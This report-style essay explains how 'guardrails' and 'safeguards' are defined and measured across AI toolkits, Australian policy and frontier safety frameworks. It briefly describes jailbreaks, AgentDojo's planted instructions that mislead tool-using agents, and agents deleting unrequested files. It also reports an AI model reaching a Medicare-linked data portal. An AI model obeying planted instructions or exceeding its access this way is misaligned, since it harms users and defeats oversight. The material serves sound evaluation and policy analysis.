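Current toolkits both run the check and act on the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent that should not do people's maths homework. A second agent reads each message and reports whether it asks for homework help. If so, a "tripwire" raises an error and the support agent never starts.

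That order is optional. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation for the JavaScript version, input guardrails run alongside the main model by default to save time. The agent may already have used its tools by the time a guardrail trips, so a developer who wants to prevent an action has to make the guardrail run first, which is slower. The same page also shows that a guardrail can be written incorrectly, because its version of the homework example has the condition backwards and would stop every request except homework.

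OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so an agent in the middle has neither. Developers can attach guardrails to their own tools, but not to some built-in tools, including the one that runs commands on a computer. OpenAI treats human approval as a separate control, whereas *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* counts escalation as one of a guardrail's functions.

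Cloud companies sell guardrails as a service. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the service checks a message against all of the customer's chosen policies at once. If the message fails, the user gets a prewritten reply. Otherwise, the service checks the model's response and can replace it or mask sensitive details. AWS also lets customers run a guardrail on any text without calling a model. AWS calls the individual filters "safeguards" and a combination of them a "guardrail".

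Microsoft defines a guardrail as "a named collection of controls". Each control specifies a risk, a point at which to look for it and an action. For models, the action can be to annotate the text, so a guardrail does not have to block anything. If an administrator assigns a guardrail to an agent, the new guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model, even if the new one is weaker.

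### Three questions about the definition

The checks in these toolkits and cloud services are separate from the model and run while it is in use. Surveys and company guides differ on whether a guardrail must have either property, and on whether training a model to refuse or giving it a system prompt counts as a guardrail.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, defines guardrails as "external defense mechanisms" that do not change the model's weights, and contrasts them with defences that rely on prompts or further training. The definition allows a guardrail to assess the model's internal features as well as text, so a probe that can block a reply would qualify. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also separates guardrails built "around" a model from the training that aligns it.

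Rebedea and colleagues use "guardrail" more broadly. They call NeMo's rules "programmable" rails and the effects of alignment training "embedded" rails. They describe prompting as the most common way for developers to add rails. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) likewise counts training a model to follow written principles as an "intrinsic" guardrail. It also counts input and output classifiers as intrinsic, though Wang and colleagues would call them external.

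An older survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), places guardrails between the user and the model but adds that they usually work by setting system prompts. System prompts don't fit that description well, because they don't inspect anything and the model may fail to follow them.

Company guides for business readers tend to define guardrails most broadly. In IBM's guide, *What are AI guardrails?*, Krantz and Jonker (2025) count policies, cleaned training data, fine-tuning and encryption as guardrails. In Salesforce's guide, *What Are AI Guardrails?*, De Leon includes policies, audit logs and human sign-off, and says that a guardrail "isn't just a content filter".

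Anthropic uses the word "guardrails" in different ways. Its *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends message screening, system prompts and bans for repeat offenders as ways to strengthen an application's guardrails. On another page, Anthropic mentions training Claude to refuse, then describes jailbreaks as attempts to bypass a model's "safety guardrails". On a third, it writes that testing shows whether training holds up or needs "additional guardrails".

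Some answers in the table are inferences from what each source includes or contrasts with guardrails.

| Source | Must it be outside the model? | Must it act at run time? | Does refusal training count? | Do system prompts count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebedea and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Large Language Model Safety* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
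| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |
| *Guardrails Between Agents* | No | No | Yes | Not stated |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AWS and Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Krantz and Jonker (IBM) | No | No | Probably, as fine-tuning | Not stated |
| De Leon (Salesforce) | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes |

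The narrow definition is useful in practice because a tester can switch off a separate component, or count its decisions, to find out what it contributes. Under the broadest definitions, almost any company can truthfully say that it has guardrails.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A filter can miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

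| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 8.7%. For every harmful request it stops, the filter also stops more than ten harmless ones. The filter is fairly accurate, but harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. In general, if *p* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

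share of flags that are correct = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags only to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%. The share also depends on how many requests are harmful. If half of them were, as in NVIDIA's moderation test, 99% of this filter's flags would be correct. A guardrail can therefore score well on a balanced test even if most of the requests it blocks in use are harmless.

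A common remedy is to send flagged requests to a slower, more thorough check, as Anthropic does with the probe in Fable 5.1. Suppose the second check flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. About 903 harmful and 500 harmless requests would remain blocked, so 64% of the blocks would be correct. However, the number of harmful requests that get through would nearly double, from 50 to about 97. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because different classifiers often wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

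### What evaluations have measured

Actual false alarm rates vary widely with the traffic. *PGuard* (2026) presents several versions of a guardrail that handles text and images. On real harmless traffic, these versions blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of text queries and 0.11% to 0.60% of mixed-media queries. If the filter in the example had a false alarm rate of 3.69%, only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct.

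Meta reports weaker results for Llama Guard 4 than the example assumes. On an in-house test, reported in the model card on NVIDIA's site, the model caught 69% of unsafe replies in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. The lower false alarm rate in those languages came with more missed unsafe replies, so it doesn't show that the filter works better there.

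*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on prompts, written reasoning and final replies. The models differed widely in how they balanced missing unsafe content against blocking safe content. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models had false alarm rates far above their miss rates at all three stages.

A guardrail that works for one purpose can fail at another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of policy violations, and the model caught 85% of them while wrongly blocking 9% of permitted items. On AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent that uses tools, it caught only 54% of the planted instructions, with a similar false alarm rate of 10%. Meta had trained it to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to forward somebody's email need not contain any. The paper concludes that calling a filter a "guardrail" "confers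 nothing beyond" its accuracy on the violations its user cares about.

Vendors differ on which violations to look for. *Lost in Localization* (2025) matched the categories of 11 guardrails to a common list. Microsoft's and OpenAI's services had a category for self-harm, but the lists for AWS and Google did not. If one service flags a message about self-harm and another lets it through, each may be applying its own policy correctly.

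Evaluators also have to establish whether the guardrail or the model stopped a request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counted a guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. The researchers put one text guardrail in front of two models and used 100 harmful prompts in each test. When the guardrail received only placeholder text, it blocked nothing, so the model produced every refusal. When it received the prompts as the attacker sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the prompts stopped. When it received the plain request behind each prompt, it blocked 98, which was 99% of the prompts stopped.

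According to the paper, a results table would describe all three set-ups identically. In practice, a guardrail does not receive the plain request behind a disguised one, so the highest figure overstates the protection. The study used one guardrail and 100 prompts per test, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems, but the method would. The method is also simple, because the guardrail returned the same message whenever it blocked a prompt, and the researchers could count those messages exactly.

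### Why no general guardrail can be perfect

Better engineering can lower these error rates, but for some policies it cannot bring both to zero. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is "decidable". A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a policy that depends on what a program will do when run generally is not.

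Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete a customer's records. Someone could run any program in a sealed simulation and add an instruction to delete the records once it finishes. The combined program breaks the policy exactly when the original program finishes, so a guardrail that judged every program correctly could also tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such guardrail can exist. A cautious guardrail could block all the forbidden programs, but it would also have to block infinitely many permitted ones.

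The proof does not give a minimum error rate, and Amer and colleagues stress that it does not show guardrails to be ineffective. A filter might make only rare mistakes on the outputs that occur in practice. They recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce something. In the filter example, that would mean specifying the 95%, the 1% and the traffic on which they were measured.

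Software can enforce rules about some actions exactly. If it observes everything a program does, it can block an attempt to delete a record without having to predict the attempt. This is a good reason to put checks next to tools, as OpenAI recommends for sensitive actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* similarly favours "symbolic" guardrails, which follow explicit rules, over "neural" ones, which learn from examples, but says it is unclear whether existing symbolic guardrails cover the requirements that arise in practice. A rule can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, but a rule that stops misleading emails is much harder to write.

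### Whether the word promises too much

Krantz and Jonker compare guardrails to highway barriers, which makes guardrails sound more reliable than they are. Drivers expect a barrier to stop nearly every car that hits it and never to stop a car that stays in its lane. The filter in the example let through one in 20 harmful requests and blocked almost 10,000 harmless ones.

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that this kind of misunderstanding exposes companies to lawsuits. They define guardrails as filters around an AI system that catch obvious problems, such as threats or hate speech. Legal trouble more often comes from replies that look normal, such as plausible but wrong medical advice. They warn that a company relying only on guardrails "may just be managing appearances". All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor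 that stands to gain if companies look beyond guardrails.

The paper's claim that guardrails generally depend on fast, computationally light methods such as word filtering is somewhat dated. Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's toolkit had a fact-checking rail in 2023. The paper's legal point is stronger, because a filter that examines one reply at a time, however sophisticated, cannot detect discrimination that appears only across thousands of hiring decisions.

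Makers of guardrails often say they are meant to be one layer of several. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using NeMo Guardrails as a "stand-alone solution", especially for safety, and recommend combining it with a model that has its own safety training. Anthropic tells developers to chain several measures together. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes content guardrails and controls on what an agent can execute as "complementary, not competing, layers".

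Layers help more when they fail on different requests. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. Adding filters also increases false alarms, because a request is blocked if either filter flags it. Two unrelated filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together block almost 2%. A company should therefore test its layers together before citing them as reassurance, since separate scores don't show how much their errors overlap.

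Part of this dispute is about what counts as a guardrail. Burt and colleagues want companies to add testing, monitoring and documented controls, much of which De Leon would already call guardrails. They also use the word in this broader sense when they write that the prevailing guardrails "need guardrails themselves".

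## Guardrails as rules for governments, companies and users

In law and management, a guardrail is usually a rule or practice that limits how people or organisations build or use AI. These policy guardrails can be duties in a statute, terms in a contract or company procedures, such as requiring a named manager to approve each new AI tool. They do not have to involve software, and an organisation can break them even if all the filters on its models work correctly.

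### Australia's ten voluntary guardrails

Australia's government has used "guardrails" in this sense more thoroughly than most. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, asks organisations to adopt ten guardrails. At the launch, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, explained the reason by citing an index in which about 80% of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, while fewer than a third followed best practice (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*).

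The table shortens the official wording in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* and groups the guardrails by the type of action they cover.

| Guardrail | Examples of what it asks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Establish, implement and publish an accountability process" | An overall owner for AI, a strategy, staff training | Organisational |
| 2. "Establish and implement a risk management process" | A decision on which risks are acceptable, and repeated assessments | Organisational, but may lead to technical controls |
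| 3. "Protect AI systems, and implement data governance measures" | Cybersecurity, and records of where data came from | Both |
| 4. "Test AI models and systems" | Pass marks, tests before release, monitoring afterwards | Both |
| 5. "Enable human control or intervention" | A competent person with the authority to step in | Both |
| 6. "Inform end-users" | Notices that AI is in use, labels or watermarks on its output | Both |
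| 7. Let affected people "challenge use or outcomes" | A complaints process and someone to run it | Organisational |
| 8. "Be transparent with other organisations" in the supply chain | Information about a system's limits and known risks | Organisational |
| 9. "Keep and maintain records" | An inventory of AI systems | Organisational |
| 10. "Engage your stakeholders" | Discussions with the people a system affects | Organisational |

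Only four of the ten guardrails have a substantial technical part, and even that part can be smaller than it sounds. When a journalist asked Husic about guardrail 5, he mentioned that governments around the world were considering a "kill switch". The standard's eight actions under that guardrail include assigning responsibility, documenting what oversight each system needs and training staff, but not building a switch.

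No guardrail on the list specifically requires a filter on a model's inputs or outputs, although a filter can be a way of complying. Suppose a shop's risk assessment finds that its chatbot may give customers wrong advice about refunds. Under guardrail 2, the shop should introduce controls and then reassess the risk. It could add an output filter or have staff answer all questions about refunds. A shop that installed the same filter without assessing any risks would have a guardrail in the software engineer's sense, but it would not have followed guardrail 2.

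The standard creates no new legal duties. Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else, so the standard also advises them to agree terms with suppliers, such as who will monitor a system and how to handle complaints, and to put these in their contracts. Once a supplier signs, the customer can enforce those terms, so a guardrail that is voluntary for the industry can become binding between two companies.

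### The proposal to make guardrails mandatory

On the day it launched the standard, the government also proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and for high-risk general-purpose models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) would have required both developers and deployers of AI systems to follow them.

According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the first nine voluntary guardrails were closely aligned with the mandatory ones. In the mandatory list, the tenth was a conformity assessment, which checks that an organisation has met the other guardrails. The organisation would have to pass it before putting a high-risk system on the market, and again after any change that significantly affected compliance. It would then receive a certificate that it could show to the public.

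Some of the mandatory versions were also more demanding. For example, developers would have had to keep illegal material out of their training data and tell the government when they trained very large models that might develop dangerous abilities.

The paper offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. Parliament could add them to existing laws sector by sector. It could pass a framework law that defined them once and left enforcement to existing regulators. Or it could pass an Australian AI Act with its own system of enforcement. The details of enforcement and liability would depend on the option chosen.

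### How anyone would check compliance

Unlike a filter, most of the ten guardrails have no error rate. An auditor would check guardrail 7 by asking to see the complaints process, the name of the person in charge and the records of past complaints. Guardrail 9 exists largely to let outsiders make such checks.

Error rates serve only as evidence for guardrail 4. The organisation sets its own pass marks, explains why they are adequate and records whether the system met them. Suppose one company decides its facial recognition system may wrongly match at most 2% of people in any ethnic group, documents its reasons and measures a rate of 1.5%. A competitor's system has a rate of 1%, but the competitor never set a limit or kept its results. Only the first company has followed the guardrail, even though the competitor's system is more accurate. An auditor could still decide that the first company's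 reasons don't justify a limit as high as 2%.

Under the voluntary standard, a system's developers should not lead its audits. The mandatory proposal was looser, since it included developers among those who might carry out conformity assessments of their own systems, along with third parties and the government. The public would have learned much less from a certificate that a company awarded itself than from one issued by a regulator.

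If a guardrail is a legal duty or a contract term, a court may make the final decision on what it required and whether the organisation complied. A company that had promised never to use a system for a certain purpose could not defend a single breach by showing that its many other uses were permitted.

### From guardrails to practices to safeguards

The government soon moved away from the word "guardrails". On 21 October 2025 it published new guidance with six "essential practices", which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes as an updated, simplified version that "evolves" the standard. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* treats it as a replacement and says it put the mandatory guardrails in doubt. The Qldr's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025) reported that the recommendations ranged from stress-testing AI systems to ensuring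 human oversight, both of which the ten guardrails had already covered.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) followed on 2 December and does not use the word "guardrail". Its safety chapter, also published separately as *Keep Australians safe*, refers businesses to the six practices and states that established laws will "remain the foundation" for addressing AI risks. Fifteen months earlier, the proposals paper had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, complains that the government never acknowledged this contradiction and abandoned the mandatory guardrails "with almost no explanation".

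Commentators disagreed on whether the government had abandoned the proposed mandatory guardrails for good. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had "dumped" them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal". According to Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, the government had decided not to proceed "at this time", after a consultation that drew more than 300 responses. Their accounts could differ because the guardrails had never become law, so Parliament had nothing to repeal.

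In its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) repeated that it would build on existing laws and said that its new AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI models, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that the government would create a regulator. In one of the incidents, an OpenAI model had gained access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health system.

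This time the government used the word "safeguards" and named specific duties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development and use, and rapid reporting of incidents, with significant penalties for companies that fail to comply. These duties apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The 2024 proposal would have applied much more widely, including to a small firm selling hiring software and the employers using it.

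The safeguards are not yet law. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that the government intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. A requirement close to part of guardrail 6 takes effect under the Privacy Act on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by the Act must state in their privacy policies when they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone.

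### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set rules for a government. Anthropic sought assurances that the American government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

People might use "guardrails", "safeguards", "restrictions" or "usage policy" for the limits Anthropic wanted, but none of these labels shows whether a limit is in a contract or in the model. A contract term against mass surveillance would bind officials, but it would not stop Claude from answering an official who ignored it. Anthropic would have to discover the breach and then seek a remedy.

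If Anthropic instead trained Claude to refuse such work, the refusal would not depend on anyone enforcing a contract. But the model might turn down lawful work that looked similar, or help with surveillance because the purpose of a set of records was unclear. A developer can also retrain its model alone, while changing a contract normally takes both sides' agreement.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument does not depend on what the contract says about weapons or surveillance, because Anthropic could influence its models even if it had agreed to every use.

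In August, a federal court in California had reached a different result on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, the company asked for a rehearing, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

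### Why politicians like the word

A roadside guardrail protects drivers without slowing them down, and many politicians want to promise something similar about AI. Many AI guardrails could also be called "restrictions", but that word draws attention to their drawbacks. At the 2024 launch, Husic said that the public "wants to be protected if things go off the rails". He also said that generative AI could be worth up to 115 billion dollars to Australia by 2030, and that getting the rules right would build trust and increase use of the technology. The proposals paper also stated that appropriate guardrails and regulation "will support innovation and increase adoption".

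The rules have drawbacks, whatever they are called. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that record keeping can be a major burden, especially for smaller companies. Kosterit reports that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, welcomed the decision to drop the mandatory guardrails because they could have stifled innovation.

Politicians can also use the word to promise action before deciding what that action will be. In January 2024, Husic said in a statement published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that Australians "want stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI". The government did not publish its list of ten guardrails until September, so until then a listener could have taken the word to mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

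"Safeguards" can be just as vague. In a 2026 press release, six ministers stated that "strong safeguards help build trust" (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Their priorities included a law that would require AI companies to address potential harms proactively, but also a plan to "examine options" in consumer law, which does not require companies to do anything. Fraser observes that most of the priorities were old policies that the government had neglected for months or years.

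The main objection to this vagueness is that it leaves unclear who must do what. Journalists at Husic's launch asked whether the mandatory guardrails would apply to overseas companies and whether there would be fines, and he left both questions to the consultation. One journalist referred to "the voluntary mandatory code", which suggests that the two lists were easy to confuse.

Responsibility is especially unclear when several companies contribute to one system. If a bank uses hiring software that another firm built on a third company's model, "test AI models and systems" does not specify which of the three must test for discrimination. The proposals paper recognised this problem and suggested giving each task to whoever was best equipped for it. It also attached a draft division of duties between developers and deployers, so the objection is stronger against the speeches than against the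 paper.

A word as broad as "guardrails" can help people agree that rules are needed before they settle the details. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had taken part in the government's expert group. On 5 September 2024 it welcomed the proposal and urged the government to adopt the guardrails "swiftly", with the aim of having them in place before the next election (AIIA, 2024).

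AIIA's support became more qualified a month later, when it responded to the details. In its submission, it warned that businesses might lack the resources to comply with complex regulations, and that new guardrails could unintentionally hold back useful tools, such as those for defending against cyberattacks. A trade body can consistently support guardrails in general and object to the burden of particular ones. But a government that counted AIIA's first statement as support for its ten rules would have overestimated the level of agreement.

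## Safeguards in the documents of AI developers and evaluators

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on severe risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The number of companies with such a policy more than doubled in 2025. In some of these documents, "safeguard" means only a protection against misuse, while in others it can mean almost any protection, including background checks on staff.

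The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the narrowest definitions, limiting "misuse safeguards" to technical measures that developers use to stop users getting harmful help from a model. A filter that a bank adds to a rented model is therefore a guardrail in the software engineer's sense but not a misuse safeguard, because the bank did not develop the model. The definition also excludes a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting files no one asked it to delete, since no user is trying to misuse the agent.

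### Five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards

AISI's guidance, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, has five principles, which also serve as steps for a developer to follow in order.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It can turn its rules for users into requirements for its technology, and it should add which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Nobody can properly test "safeguards must prevent cyberattacks" without knowing who is attacking, because safeguards that stop a teenager who tries for an afternoon may not stop a criminal group that has a year.

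Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. These can include safeguards that block harmful behaviour, safeguards that keep attackers out, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. An example of the last type would be a procedure for retraining a filter whenever someone publishes a new jailbreak. The developer does not have to show commercially sensitive details to everyone involved.

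The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Red-teamers can attack the whole system or one component, and the developer can run automated attacks or test the safeguards on existing datasets. A dataset is easy to reuse but contains only known attacks, while a good red team looks for new ones. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

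In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. In the fifth, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so, and decides whether this justification is sufficient. AISI recommends sharing it with outside reviewers and sees value in publishing a version without the sensitive details.

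A developer that follows this order has to commit to a requirement before it sees the results, which makes it harder to adjust the requirement to fit them. But the steps do not include a pass mark, so whether a red team needed five hours or 500 to find a serious jailbreak, the developer would still have to decide if that figure justified releasing the model.

### From test results to a decision

AISI worked with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises. The paper sketches a model argument, or safety case, for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could contribute to some large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of that harm above a threshold.

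The developer first has red-teamers estimate how much effort an attacker would need to evade the safeguards. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so they can test components separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", where uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the AI. The model's other inputs are test results showing what the AI could do without safeguards, and assumptions about who might attempt the harm and how. It produces an estimate of the risk, which the developer can compare with the threshold.

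A much simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.5% chance with the assistant's full help. Anyone who fails to get past the safeguards is no better off than before. Then

extra successful attacks per year = *n* × *s* × (*a* − *b*)

where *n* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and *a* and *b* are the chances of success with and without the assistant's help. With these figures, the result is 100 × *s* × 0.004, or 0.4*s*.

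Suppose the developer sets a limit of 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. It estimates from the red team's results that 10% of attackers would have the skill and patience to get past the safeguards.

| Situation | Share of attackers who get past | Extra successful attacks per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 0.40 | No |
| Safeguards at launch | 10% | 0.04 | Yes |
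| Weakest acceptable safeguards | 12.5% | 0.05 | Just |
| After an easy jailbreak spreads | 20% | 0.08 | No |

The developer could launch the assistant but would have to keep monitoring the risk. AISI suggests doing this continuously, through repeated testing or a bounty programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer can improve the safeguards or change how it offers the assistant.

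The developer's reaction time then becomes part of the argument. Suppose the share of attackers who get past the safeguards rises by one percentage point a month. A developer that needs a month to respond must start responding by the time the share reaches 11.5%. One that needs three months would have to start at 9.5%, so it could not justify launching at 10%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses a reaction time of one month as "an arbitrary stand-in" for the time a real developer could conservatively expect to need.

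The conclusion also depends on figures that cannot be found by testing the safeguards. If 200 people a year attempted the attack instead of 100, the extra risk at launch would be 0.08, well over the limit, even with the same safeguards and red-team results. A developer can rarely know how many people would attempt something so serious, so a precise answer may rest largely on a guess. The calculation is still useful because a critic can see which figure to dispute.

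AISI presents its safety case as one of several options. A developer could instead argue that its model is not capable enough to add much risk even without safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an "inability safety case" and contrasts it with a "control safety case", which relies on specific measures against misuse. Society can also prepare for new capabilities, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would reduce the harm whatever the developer did.

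### What three companies count as a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have policies for deciding what protections a dangerous model needs. The three companies and AISI use "safeguard" in overlapping but different senses.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closest to AISI in how it uses "safeguards". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy's general term is "mitigations", which Anthropic promises to describe in regular reports under "security, deployment safeguards, and alignment". The policy therefore treats protecting the weights from theft and keeping the model from misbehaving as mitigations, but not as safeguards. Its plans for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons include "classifier guards", exemptions from them for trusted users, and bug bounties.

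Anthropic previously used "safeguards" more broadly. In plans from October 2024, which are still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), "ASL-3 safeguards" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) covered both deployment and security. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard set out what Anthropic had to achieve in each area. The planned security safeguards included decoy model weights to attract intruders and searches of the premises for surveillance devices. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "AI Safety Level" for the protections a model would need at each level of capability. The current policy still mentions "ASL-3 protections", but its recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument from developers that a model is safe, instead of assigning each model a level.

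Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) uses "safeguards" in a much wider sense, which includes measures that are not separate pieces of software. OpenAI divides safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model, meaning one that might cause severe harm by itself. The first group includes refusal training, automatic blocking, bans and identity checks. The second includes limits on internet access, human approval of an agent's actions, and logs that nobody can edit.

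OpenAI also lists "interpretability-based approaches", such as steering a model's activations, as possible safeguards. In the same document, it lists "security controls" to protect its models separately from safeguards, but then counts them as safeguards when it requires "additional safeguards (safety and security controls)" for the most dangerous models. A model that could help novices create known biological threats needs both safeguards against misuse and security controls that meet the "High standard", a required level of protection.

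Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. The page discusses the safeguards that Critical capabilities require and has sections on cyber abuse and on "alignment & monitoring", so OpenAI still uses "safeguards" in the broad sense.

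Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses "mitigation" as its general term, as Anthropic does. It divides mitigations into security mitigations, such as preventing the theft of weights, and deployment mitigations, which include safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. Safeguards against misuse may include "safety post-training", account moderation, user verification and the detection and patching of jailbreaks. Safeguards against misalignment may include auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can do. Google uses numbered "security levels" where Anthropic once had a security standard.

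One sentence in Google's framework departs from this scheme. It uses the term "established safeguards" for the controls Google says it already uses against misuse by its own staff, such as background checks and access restrictions. The document therefore applies the word "safeguard" to a personnel check as well as a training method.

The table compares the main uses of the word. Where a document does not name a measure, the entry gives the closest wording.

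| Measure | AI Security Institute guidance | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fits the definition | Not named; "restrictions on model behavior" could include it | Yes | Yes, as "safety post-training" |
| Filters | Fit the definition | Yes, as "classifier guards" | Yes | Not named; "monitoring" and "jailbreak detection" come close |
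| Account bans | Yes, as access safeguards | Not named; "acting on Usage Policy violations" could include them | Yes | Yes, as "account moderation" |
| Security of model weights | Outside the guidance | Separate, as "security" | Usually separate, as "security controls" | Separate, as "security mitigations" |
| Protection against misaligned behaviour | Outside the definition | Separate, as "alignment" | Yes | Yes |
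| General term for all protections | None | "Mitigations" | "Safeguards", usually alongside "security controls" | "Mitigations" |

The documents are most consistent on the theft of model weights, which they mostly treat separately from safeguards. They differ most on misalignment. OpenAI and Google describe how they protect people from a model that acts against its instructions under "safeguards", while Anthropic does so under "alignment".

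### Twelve policies side by side

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, lists "information security measures" separately from "deployment safeguards". In its more detailed headings, it calls them "model weight security" and "model deployment mitigations". Deployment mitigations are measures, in the model or in how people access it, to prevent the unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. METR found deployment mitigations in all 12 policies and weight security in every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver.

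The companies often don't follow METR's distinction in their own wording. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes its second level of protection against theft as "intermediate safeguards", and Microsoft writes of "security safeguards". Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a dangerous model and then divides its protections into safety measures and security measures. It calls parts of the safety measures "guardrails", and the security measures are supposed to protect these from tampering. To compare the policies, METR had to sort the measures by what they do, regardless of what each company calls them.

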